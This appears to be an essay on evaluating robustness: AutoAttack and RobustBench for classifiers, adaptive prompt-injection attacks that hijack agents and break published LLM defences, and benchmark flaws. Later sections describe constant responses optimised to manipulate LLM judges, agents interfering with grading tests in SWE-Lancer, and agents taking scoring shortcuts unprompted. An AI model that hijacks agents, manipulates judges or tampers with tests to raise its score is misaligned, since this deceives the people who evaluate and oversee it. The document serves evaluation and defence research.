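A contest can take a minimum only over the attacks that people enter. Image-classifier researchers have instead settled on a strong reference attack, AutoAttack, that anyone can run on a new defence. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They wanted a test that didn't depend on the evaluator's skill, because even papers that tried to follow Carlini and colleagues' guidelines had published poor evaluations.

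Croce and Hein traced many failures of PGD to two choices. One is the step size, which the evaluator normally fixes in advance. Their version, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of twice the budget and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check increased the loss, or the attack has stopped finding better images, it halves the step size and restarts from the best image so far. The evaluator chooses only the number of steps.

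The other choice is the loss. A classifier gives each label a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits to probabilities. Multiplying every logit by 100 leaves the classifier's answers unchanged, but pushes the top label's probability so close to 1 that a computer may round it to exactly 1. The gradient of the usual loss, cross-entropy, then rounds to zero and PGD stops moving. Croce and Hein found nearly the same problem in a published CIFAR-10 model whose logits had not been rescaled. Dividing them by a constant gave a much more accurate estimate of the model's robustness.

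Their replacement is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). If $z_y$ is the correct label's logit, and $z_{(1)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the largest and third-largest logits, the loss is

$$\text{DLR} = -\,\frac{z_y - \max_{i \neq y} z_i}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}}.$$

The difference of logits ratio (DLR) loss is positive only when the classifier is wrong. If the logits are 10, 8 and 4 and the first label is correct, the loss is −2/6, or −0.33. Multiplying all three logits by 100 doesn't change the loss, so a defence can't look more robust to an attack using this loss just by scaling up its logits.

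Changing the loss lowered accuracy more than changing the step size. Across 43 defended models, the standard PGD setting that was most often the strongest reduced average accuracy to 54.8% with cross-entropy loss. Auto-PGD reduced it to 54.0% with the same loss and to 48.5% with DLR loss.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn, each only on the images that have survived so far:

- Auto-PGD with cross-entropy
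- Auto-PGD with a targeted form of DLR, aimed at nine wrong labels
- FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error
- Square Attack, which uses up to 5,000 queries and no gradients

AutoAttack counts an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under all four attacks. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases, accuracy was lower than the papers had reported, and for 13 models it was more than 10 points lower. They present AutoAttack as a minimum test for any new defence, not as the ultimate attack.

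### RobustBench

RobustBench is the public leaderboard built on AutoAttack. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) explain in *RobustBench* that it needed a fixed attack because an earlier site, RobustML, relied on outsiders to test the claims it collected about defences, and they did so too rarely to give an overview of the field. RobustBench's organisers run AutoAttack on each model and also record the result of any outside attack that does better. On a separate leaderboard for naturally occurring damage to images, they average accuracy over the types of damage, because no attacker is choosing among them.

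Croce and colleagues exclude three kinds of classifier from their leaderboard so that one attack can fit every entry: those whose gradients are generally zero, those whose output is partly random, and those that solve an optimisation problem each time they classify an image. All three tend to mask gradients, and testing them properly usually requires an adaptive attack. The restrictions keep out even good defences of these kinds. Croce and colleagues accept that this may bias the leaderboard and say they would lift the restrictions if somebody found a reliable standard test.

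AutoAttack can also overestimate the robustness of models that follow the rules. One such model had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%, which AutoAttack reduced to 18.5%. Square Attack had done much better than the gradient attacks, which is a sign of gradient masking, and running it from 30 random starts instead of one lowered the accuracy to 7.4%. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points beyond the gradient attacks.

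Defences can also overfit a fixed attack, whether or not their designers intend it. RobustBench's CIFAR-10 leaderboard includes MeanSparse, a 2024 method that adds an operation to a network somebody else has already adversarially trained. The leaderboards for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 labels, also list the original networks, so readers can see what the operation contributes.

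| Robust accuracy, % | Original network | With MeanSparse, under AutoAttack | With MeanSparse, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 73.71 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
| CIFAR-100 | 42.66 | 44.78 | 42.25 |

Under AutoAttack, MeanSparse appears to add about two points. Under the stronger attack, which uses BPDA to get round operations with poor gradients, both modified networks score slightly below the originals. The apparent gain was probably due to a small amount of gradient masking. RobustBench ranks MeanSparse second on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, although it would be first on both by AutoAttack alone. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) sorts RobustBench's models by their AutoAttack scores and so describes MeanSparse as the most robust on CIFAR-10.

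AutoAttack is still the usual reference attack, and *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026), a preprint from September, calls it the standard tool. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) cites work by Lorenz and colleagues, who found that AutoAttack's perturbations are easy to detect and that its results depend on image resolution. *Beyond Accuracy* uses a simpler combination of FGSM and PGD. Two of its training set-ups improved robustness under that combination but not under AutoAttack. The differences were not statistically significant, but this pattern is expected when a weaker attack makes a defence look more robust than it is.

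Researchers have also begun to test whether language models can write the adaptive attacks that a fixed reference lacks. *AutoAdvExBench* (2025) set models from 2024 and early 2025 to break defences on their own, and lists each defence's clean accuracy beside its accuracy under every attack. Four AI systems reduced one defence's accuracy from 84.6% to 83.8%, 82.7%, 4.1% and 0.7%. The average of the four, 42.8%, would suggest a moderately robust defence, even though the strongest attack left almost no accuracy. The benchmark sorts defences by the lowest figure. Another defence kept its clean accuracy of 80.0% under every attack listed. Without a stronger attack for comparison, this could mean either that the defence is strong or that the attacks did nothing.

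### A stronger attack on an agent

Language-model agents have no equivalent of AutoAttack, and the attacks supplied with a benchmark can go out of date quickly. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US AI Safety Institute (since renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI), demonstrates this with tests on AgentDojo. This framework from ETH Zurich simulates an agent's work in an office workspace, travel booking, Slack and banking. In each test, the data that the agent reads for a legitimate task contain an injected instruction to do a harmful one.

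The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's attacks. The strongest baseline attack hijacked it 11% of the time. Testers from the institute and its British counterpart then developed new attacks against this model, using a random subset of the workspace tasks. On the tasks they had held back, the best new attack succeeded 81% of the time. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so their success did not depend only on details of the workspace tasks.

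The 11% was an accurate success rate for an old attack, but it would mislead a reader who took it as the model's risk of being hijacked. The new model was much more robust than its predecessor against the old attacks, but that alone does not show how the two would compare under attacks developed for each.

CAISI also looked separately at five malicious tasks, which ranged from sending a harmless email to stealing and deleting files. The average success rate was 57%, but some tasks succeeded much more often than others. When the testers made 25 attempts at each task, the average rose to 80%. If every task had had a 57% chance per attempt, all five would almost certainly have succeeded within 25 attempts, so at least one must have had a very low chance. An average over tasks can hide a weakness just as an average over attacks can, and these tasks also differ in how much harm they do.

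### Twelve defences for language models

In the largest retest of this kind, *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues attacked 12 published defences. Some of the original evaluations used fixed lists of known attack prompts. Others used general-purpose automated attacks with little computing power and didn't adapt them to the defence. For each defence, Nasr and colleagues chose an attack from a few general families, including reinforcement learning and an automated search, and ran it with plenty of computing power. They also checked the successes by hand.

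| Defence | What it does | ASR under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text that the model should trust | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | Over 95% |
| RPO | Adds an optimised protective prompt | 98% |
| Circuit Breakers | Trains the model on attacks | 100% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on attacks | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Detect and block suspicious text | Over 90% |
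| PIGuard | Detects and blocks suspicious text | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the defence |

AgentDojo's static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against the two defences at the top of the table, and 2% against MetaSecAlign. The other two of the 12 defences, StruQ and Data Sentinel, also failed. StruQ, which trains the model on attacks, failed in every case tested. Data Sentinel uses a hidden test question to detect tampering, and its designers had reported that it missed almost nothing.

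One reason for the gap is that several defences were designed using known attacks. A defence trained on a list of attacks, or on similar ones, should do well when an evaluator replays that list. Nasr and colleagues compare this to image classifiers, where training on a fixed set of altered images also failed, and only training that generated new attacks as it went gave lasting robustness.

The figures in the table can't be used to rank the defences, because the benchmarks and attacks differed. PIGuard's 71% could mean that it is more robust than the other detectors or that the search worked less well on it. Nasr and colleagues also didn't try to measure how much effort an attacker needs to break each defence. They argue that a defence is not secure if it can be broken in a day on a cluster of processors. That is a reasonable standard against a determined attacker, though they acknowledge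 that a company facing mostly casual attackers may still benefit from a detector.

The team also ran a contest in which more than 500 people attacked the defences, and compared their results with a baseline. On a selected set of scenarios, the static attack never succeeded, the automated search succeeded in 69%, and the participants together succeeded in all of them. The comparison favours the participants, since a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. But an organiser who had run only the static attack would have reported that the defences held in every scenario.

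### Why the undefended model is needed

A low attack success rate (ASR) can mean that the defence is good or that the attacks are weak. Running the same attacks on the same model without the defence helps to tell which. If an attack succeeds 3% of the time with the defence and 90% without it, the defence stopped about 97% of the successes. If the rate without the defence is only 4%, the attacks were weak, and the 3% is almost no evidence that the defence works, because the difference is one success in 100 attempts.

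A high success rate against the undefended model shows that the attacks work on something, but not that they are a fair test of the defence. Attacks tuned to the undefended model will usually break it, and may then fail on the defended one only because nobody has adjusted them. DEEPSEC made the mistake of testing defences with such unadjusted attacks. Evaluators should therefore let the attacker adapt to both models before comparing them. Nasr and colleagues did something close to this with the defence Data Sentinel. The attacker tried to make a model perform a task other than the user's, and the model did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as an undefended model would have. For defences that only change the prompt, they saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence.

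Comparison with an undefended model also shows how much a defence reduces accuracy on clean images. Bunzel compared 186 adversarially trained models from RobustBench with undefended networks of the same or a similar design. For CIFAR-10 with an $L_\infty$ budget of 8/255, the defended models were on average 7.6 points less accurate on clean images, or 7.9 points when he counted only exact matches of design. On CIFAR-100, the gap for exact matches was 14.0 points.

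The CIFAR-10 models averaged 53.4% accuracy under AutoAttack. If an undefended network gets almost nothing right under the same attack, the average defence gains about 53 points on attacked images and loses 7.6 on clean ones. By the formula for trading clean against robust accuracy, it is worthwhile only if attackers send more than roughly 12% of the images. The threshold is lower for the best models because they lose less on clean images and gain more under attack.

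Recent public contests don't always supply such a reference. In a large contest hosted by Gray Swan, an AI security company, over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 leading models. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that every model failed at least once. But at the average of about 19,000 attempts per model, even a model that was hijacked only once in 5,000 attempts would have had a 98% chance of failing at least once. The summary mentions neither a baseline attack nor a deliberately undefended model.

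The contest does allow comparisons between models, which differed sharply in how many successful attacks the entrants found. More capable models were not consistently safer. The organisers then replayed the successful attacks on other models. Attacks that worked on the more robust models were particularly likely to work on the less robust ones, but not the other way round. A benchmark that collects its reference attacks from easily broken models will therefore make a more robust model look safer than it is. Collecting them from the most robust models available gives later entrants a harder test.

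## Can a system that does nothing win?

Trivial defences, such as a classifier that always gives the same label, a model that refuses every request or an agent that never acts, resist attack but do no useful work. Whether one of them wins a benchmark depends on the scoring method.

A classifier that labels every photograph "cat" has a robust accuracy of 10% on a test set with ten equally common labels. This is the same as its clean accuracy, and almost any real defence beats it. But some benchmarks report the attack success rate only on images that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The classifier gets a perfect score on these benchmarks, because those images are all cats and no attack can change its label.

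A model that refuses every prompt gets perfect robust accuracy on a jailbreak benchmark if all the prompts are harmful. Similarly, a malware detector that flags every program gets a perfect score if the organiser tests it only on malicious ones. To prevent this, the test has to include cases where the constant answer is wrong, such as harmless requests or ordinary programs.

### Charging for refusals

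Let $s$ be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses under attack, and $u$ the share of harmless requests that it answers. A model that refuses everything has $s=1$ and $u=0$, and one that answers everything has $s=0$ and $u=1$. A model that ignores the request and refuses at random with probability $r$ has $s=r$ and $u=1-r$. For all of these models

$$s+u-1 = 0,$$

while a perfect model scores 1. If an organiser averages $s$ and $u$ instead, every one of them gets 50%, which can look respectable in a table.

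Combining the two numbers still loses information. A model with $s=0.99$ and $u=0.60$ has the same total as one with $s=0.80$ and $u=0.79$, but the first refuses 40% of honest users and the second complies with 20% of attacks. Readers with different needs would choose differently, so they need to see both figures.

Some contests let a classifier abstain, or decline to label an image. This is often sensible when someone has tampered with the image. But if the score excludes abstentions, a classifier can get 100% by labelling only the one image it is most confident about. Organisers can prevent this by limiting the share of clean images on which a classifier may abstain. The limit should not apply to attacked images, where abstaining may be correct.

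Even when a benchmark limits how often a defence may abstain, the defence can raise its measured accuracy by abstaining on images it would get wrong. Suppose a classifier would get 90 of 100 clean images right and may abstain on 20. If it skips the 20 it is least certain about, and those include all ten mistakes, its accuracy on the rest is 100%. Benchmarks therefore have to report the share of images answered alongside the accuracy.

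The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge was stricter. It counted unclassified inputs in the attacker's favour, so abstaining was penalised as much as a wrong answer. It also required every classifier to be stateless (handling one image at a time with no memory of earlier ones) and deterministic (always giving the same answer to the same image), which ruled out other easy ways to look robust.

Brendel and colleagues wrote the first of these rules to stop models from memorising clean images and then recognising altered copies. If an attack's first query was the clean image, a model with a memory could store it and give the same label to anything similar. The attack would then need a very large change to get a different label. The model would seem extremely robust, but only because it had already received the original, which a real attacker has no reason to send. The organisers checked for this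 by testing whether a model's answers depended on earlier inputs.

The rule against randomness kept attacks from wasting their limited queries. If a model's answer sometimes changed by chance, an attacker could not tell whether the last alteration had helped. Brendel and colleagues point out that noise inside a model easily defeats most existing attacks. Their noisy baseline complied with the rule because its noise was fixed. Like RobustBench's similar restriction, the rule also excluded genuine defences that rely on randomness.

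Benchmarks for agents need a rule for missing answers too. In *CogArena* (Fernandez, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), agents take part in ten psychology experiments through a web browser. If a task returns no scores, for instance because the agent crashed, it counts as zero in the agent's average. Leaving it out would reward an agent for abandoning the tasks it does badly on. Every session in the study returned scores, so Fernandez and colleagues never had to apply the rule.

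CogArena also shows that doing nothing is not always the best trivial strategy. Half of the usual score depends on whether an agent's responses show patterns typical of people. A pattern earns 1 if it is statistically significant in the expected direction, and 0.5 if the direction is right but the result is not significant. An agent that responds at random should get the direction right about half the time and so earn roughly a quarter of these marks. An agent that submits nothing would earn none. Fernandez and colleagues therefore report a random agent's score as the floor.

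### An agent that never acts

Security tests for agents can use the same two-sided scoring. In AgentDojo, for example, an evaluator can measure how often the agent obeys the injected instruction (the hijacking rate) and how often it still finishes the user's task. An agent that does nothing would score 0% on both. It would rank first by hijacking rate alone, but last by the share of tests in which the agent finishes the task and ignores the attacker.

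A defence that does nothing some of the time is harder to spot. Say that an undefended agent completes 80% of its users' tasks and attackers hijack it in 20% of tests. Now add a defence that makes the agent quit at the start of half the tests, chosen at random. The hijacking rate falls to 10%, which sounds like good protection, but the agent now completes only 40% of tasks. If it quits with probability $q$, the two rates become

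$$20(1-q)\% \quad\text{and}\quad 80(1-q)\%,$$

which trace a straight line on the chart from the undefended agent to the agent that does nothing. A real defence has to do better than this line. At a hijacking rate of 10%, for example, it should complete well over 40% of tasks.

This assumes that the benchmark correctly measures whether the agent has completed the user's task. If doing nothing earns credit, the idle agent's usefulness score rises while its hijacking rate stays at zero, and it may appear to be the best agent on the chart. Researchers have found this kind of error in a popular benchmark of agents' ordinary abilities.

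### When an unchanged database counts as success

In τ-bench, an agent plays a customer-service worker for an airline or an online shop. It talks to a simulated customer and makes changes to a database, and the benchmark compares the result with the correct final database. Some tasks are deliberately impossible. *AI Agent Benchmarks Are Broken* (Kang, 2025) describes one in which a customer wants to cancel a ticket and get a refund. A competent agent looks up the ticket, finds that it is non-refundable, and refuses, so the correct final database is the same as the original. An agent that stops immediately also leaves the database unchanged, so it passes.

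*Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent running on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had scored lower on the airline tasks, at 35%.

The GPT-4o agent's score of 35% is hard to interpret. Out of every 100 airline tasks, 38 are impossible. The agent might have passed 35 of those and none of the 62 possible tasks, or 35 of the possible tasks (56%) and none of the impossible ones. Rescaling the score against a floor of 38% would not help, because an agent that tries to do its job can fail the impossible tasks by changing something it should have left alone. Reporting separate scores for the possible and impossible tasks would show what the agent can do. The benchmark could also require the agent to look up the ticket or give the customer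 the correct reason for refusing.

In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026) tested τ-bench again and found that doing nothing still passed 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3%, because these tasks require neither a change to the database nor any output. The scoring otherwise worked as it should. A recorded run that had passed received full marks when the team replayed it, and zero when they corrupted a database entry or changed an answer. None of these checks required calling a language model, so an organiser could run them at almost no cost before releasing a benchmark.

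Zhu and colleagues also tested an agent that prints the whole database in its reply. For 2% of the airline tasks and 3.6% of the retail tasks, τ-bench checks whether the reply contains a piece of text from the database, so this agent passes them whatever the customer asked. Because printing doesn't change the database, the agent also passes the impossible tasks, which brings its airline score to about 40%.

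Another benchmark, WebArena, tests agents on websites and includes tasks whose correct answer is "N/A". The language model that grades these tasks accepts an empty reply. Zhu and colleagues estimate that this and other grading problems inflate WebArena scores by 1.4 to 5.2 percentage points. That is far less than on τ-bench, but it could still change the ranking of agents with similar scores.

### Empty and invented data

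Zhang and colleagues found a more serious scoring error in their own benchmark, ComtradeBench. An agent downloads trade records from a simulated service that sometimes fails or sends duplicates, then submits the cleaned records with a summary and a log of what it did. The original scorer awarded points for six qualities but never compared the records with the correct ones. It judged correctness, for instance, by checking whether the number of records matched the number the agent claimed to have submitted.

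The team gave the scorer three prepared submissions, all with tidy summaries and the same log. They also calculated F1 against the correct records.

| Submission | Benchmark's own score | F1 against the correct records |
|---|---|---|
| No records | 0.648 | 0 |
| Invented records | 0.987 | 0 |
| Correct records | 0.987 | 1 |

The empty submission got full marks for completeness. It also got full marks for robustness, because the scorer rewarded an agent for logging that it had retried a failed request, even if it never obtained the data.

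Real agents sometimes submit empty files too. In 16 of 30 runs on one ComtradeBench task, GPT-4o repeated a request that the service rejected, gave up, and submitted a file with no records. It stated in the log that it had been unable to fetch the data. On the same task, Llama 3.3 70B submitted no correct records in its five runs, yet the original scorer gave it an average of 0.523. The score for an empty submission can therefore raise the average of any agent that often gives up.

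An agent consists of a language model and the software around it. On ComtradeBench, that software handled most of the task. It repeated failed requests, removed duplicates and submitted the result. Two leading models each scored 97.5 out of 100, while the same software with a few fixed rules in place of the model scored 96.8. This baseline revealed how much the software contributed, which an empty submission would not have done. When Zhang and colleagues made the models do the software's work themselves and scored them against the correct records, eight models that had been indistinguishable scored from 0 to 0.974.

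### The degenerate-agent check

Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboards*, turn these lessons into a rule for deciding which metrics to publish. Let $f$ be the metric, $a_\varnothing$ an agent that does nothing, and $a_{\text{ref}}$ a real agent that serves as the reference. The metric may be a headline result only if

$$f(a_\varnothing) + \varepsilon \le f(a_{\text{ref}}), \qquad \varepsilon > 0.$$

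A team at EPAM Systems, a software company, calls this the degenerate-agent check. It came out of their work on an agent that translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. An empty translation scored better than the real agent on every headline metric they had published until then.

One of the faulty metrics was the share of translations that PostgreSQL accepted. PostgreSQL will accept a function without checking that the things it refers to exist, so an agent could raise its score by wrapping code in functions, whether or not the code worked. About 78% of the passes were no evidence of working code. On this metric, the real agent appeared about 6 percentage points worse than a reference translation. When the team counted only the remaining passes, the difference shrank to 0.45 points, which was not statistically significant.

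The other metric compared the translated code's output with the original's. It gave a perfect 1.0 when both outputs were empty. Oracle printed nothing for 11 of the first 20 pieces of code the team examined, so an empty translation, which also prints nothing, would score at least 11/20, or 0.55. A real agent that averaged 0.8 on those 11 pieces and 0.2 on the other nine would score only 0.53, even though it had translated some of the code correctly.

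A score like this can also fall when an agent improves. Grynets and colleagues taught their agent to reproduce an error that Oracle raises in certain queries. The number of accepted translations then fell, because two that had returned an empty value now correctly raised the error. The team therefore forbids automatically tuning an agent towards any metric that fails the check, since this would reward the agent for doing less. They later compared 216 pieces of translated code with a real Oracle database and could show that 108 were correct.

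The inequality leaves two choices to the evaluator. The first is the margin, $\varepsilon$, which must be positive and should be larger than the random variation between runs. In one of EPAM's tests, two identical runs of 20 cases differed by 0.056, so a 0.02 lead over the empty agent would have been only weak evidence that a real agent was better.

The choice of reference agent matters even more. On the airline tasks in τ-bench, an agent that does nothing scores 38%. The tasks fail the check if the reference is the GPT-4o agent, which scores 35%, but pass easily if the reference agent scores 60%. A flawed benchmark therefore becomes more likely to pass as agents improve. Evaluators should publish the null agent's score itself and explain any score above zero.

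ComtradeBench's original scorer would also pass. The correct submission beat the empty one by 0.339, far more than any reasonable margin, but invented records scored the same as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues catch this with a stricter test, in which a correct submission has to beat every prepared submission of lower quality, including an empty one, an invented one and one full of duplicates. The stricter test takes a little more work, because somebody has to think of the bad submissions and know the correct answer.

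### A constant answer that beat real models

Even a null score close to zero may only mean that the evaluator tried the wrong constant. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested benchmarks that use a language model as the judge. Its entries, called null models, returned the same text for every question. On AlpacaEval 2.0, the judge picks the better of two responses, one from the model and one from a reference model, for each of 805 instructions, so a text that answers none of them should never win.

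The team first used ChatGPT to write dozens of persuasive texts, including some containing a request for a high rating or a claim to meet every criterion. Their win rates were below 1% with a 2023 version of GPT-4 as the judge. An organiser who had tried only these texts would have had good reason to think the benchmark was safe.

Zheng and colleagues then wrote a constant response that exploited the layout of the judge's prompt, so that the judge confused the submission with the surrounding instructions. To improve it, they added a prefix and refined the prefix by random search, making small changes and keeping those that raised the judge's score. The table compares both versions with the best verified model on each leaderboard at the time. The AlpacaEval figures include a correction for response length.

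| Benchmark | Hand-written constant | After random search | Best verified model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, win rate | 76.8% | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard-Auto, win rate | 67.2% | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench, score out of 10 | 7.75 | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Keeping the test questions secret would not have prevented this. The team tuned the prefix on a public set of other instructions, and it worked on questions they had not used. AlpacaEval introduced a correction for length to stop models from winning with long-winded answers, but the constant response was short, and the correction raised its win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%.

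These results are for one judge from 2023, so they do not show how easily a constant response would fool a current one. The more lasting lesson is the gap between plain and optimised constants. A plain constant, like random noise added to an image, tests the judge only on input that nobody has optimised, so its win rate below 1% did not rule out 86.5% for an optimised one.

### Flaws that only an active agent can reach

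Because a null agent takes no actions, it also cannot reveal flaws that an agent must act to exploit. Many agent benchmarks give an agent access to files, programs and the web, and any of these may offer a way to raise the score without doing the task. In SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of programming jobs, Zhu and colleagues found that an agent could score 100% without solving any task by interfering with the tests used to grade it.

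*Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces BenchJack, a tool that looks for such flaws automatically. It directs a coding agent to study how a benchmark computes its scores, list the weaknesses, and prove them by getting as high a score as possible without doing the tasks. The agent may use only the information and actions that a model would have in a normal run.

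BenchJack found 219 flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks and achieved near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. The flaws fell into eight groups. Among the most basic were poor separation between the agent and the scorer, correct answers left where the agent could find them, and scorers that relied on output the agent could alter. Another group was language-model judges that a submission can manipulate, the weakness that Zheng and colleagues had exploited. Some flaws are not dangerous alone, such as unnecessary internet access when nothing useful is online, but several small ones can combine to make a high score easy to get.

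Agents take such routes without anyone telling them to. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?*, examined records of 2,385 runs on 15 benchmarks. They measured the damage by the difference between the score an agent got through a shortcut and the score it got, or would have got, on the same task without one:

$$G = S_{\text{exploit}} - S_{\text{intended}}.$$

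Where they could make this comparison, the difference ranged from 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale of 0 to 1. They had already found a problem in these cases, so the figures are not an estimate of how much the average benchmark score is inflated.

Whether something counts as a shortcut also depends on the benchmark's purpose. In one of the cases, the task was to design an efficient procedure for sorting numbers. The agent submitted the best published design and got full marks, and its record showed no sign that it had searched for a design itself. The answer was correct, and it is misleading only if the task was supposed to measure discovery rather than recall.

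Shao and colleagues add that a score can mislead even if the agent did nothing clever, as when a scorer gives credit for an empty file. The idle agent on τ-bench's airline tasks is an example. If doing nothing should score zero, then $G$ is 0.38, the agent's entire score. Running a null agent is an easy way to find this kind of error, but finding the flaws in SWE-Lancer requires an agent that actively tries to cheat.

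Wang and colleagues also used BenchJack to repair benchmarks, by alternately finding flaws and patching them. On four benchmarks without fatal design flaws, the share of tasks that BenchJack could exploit fell from nearly 100% to below 10%. On WebArena and OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop computing, it reached zero within three rounds. A zero from BenchJack is much stronger evidence that a benchmark resists exploitation than a zero from a null agent, because BenchJack searches for exploits. But BenchJack is only one attacker, and a more capable agent might find flaws that it missed.
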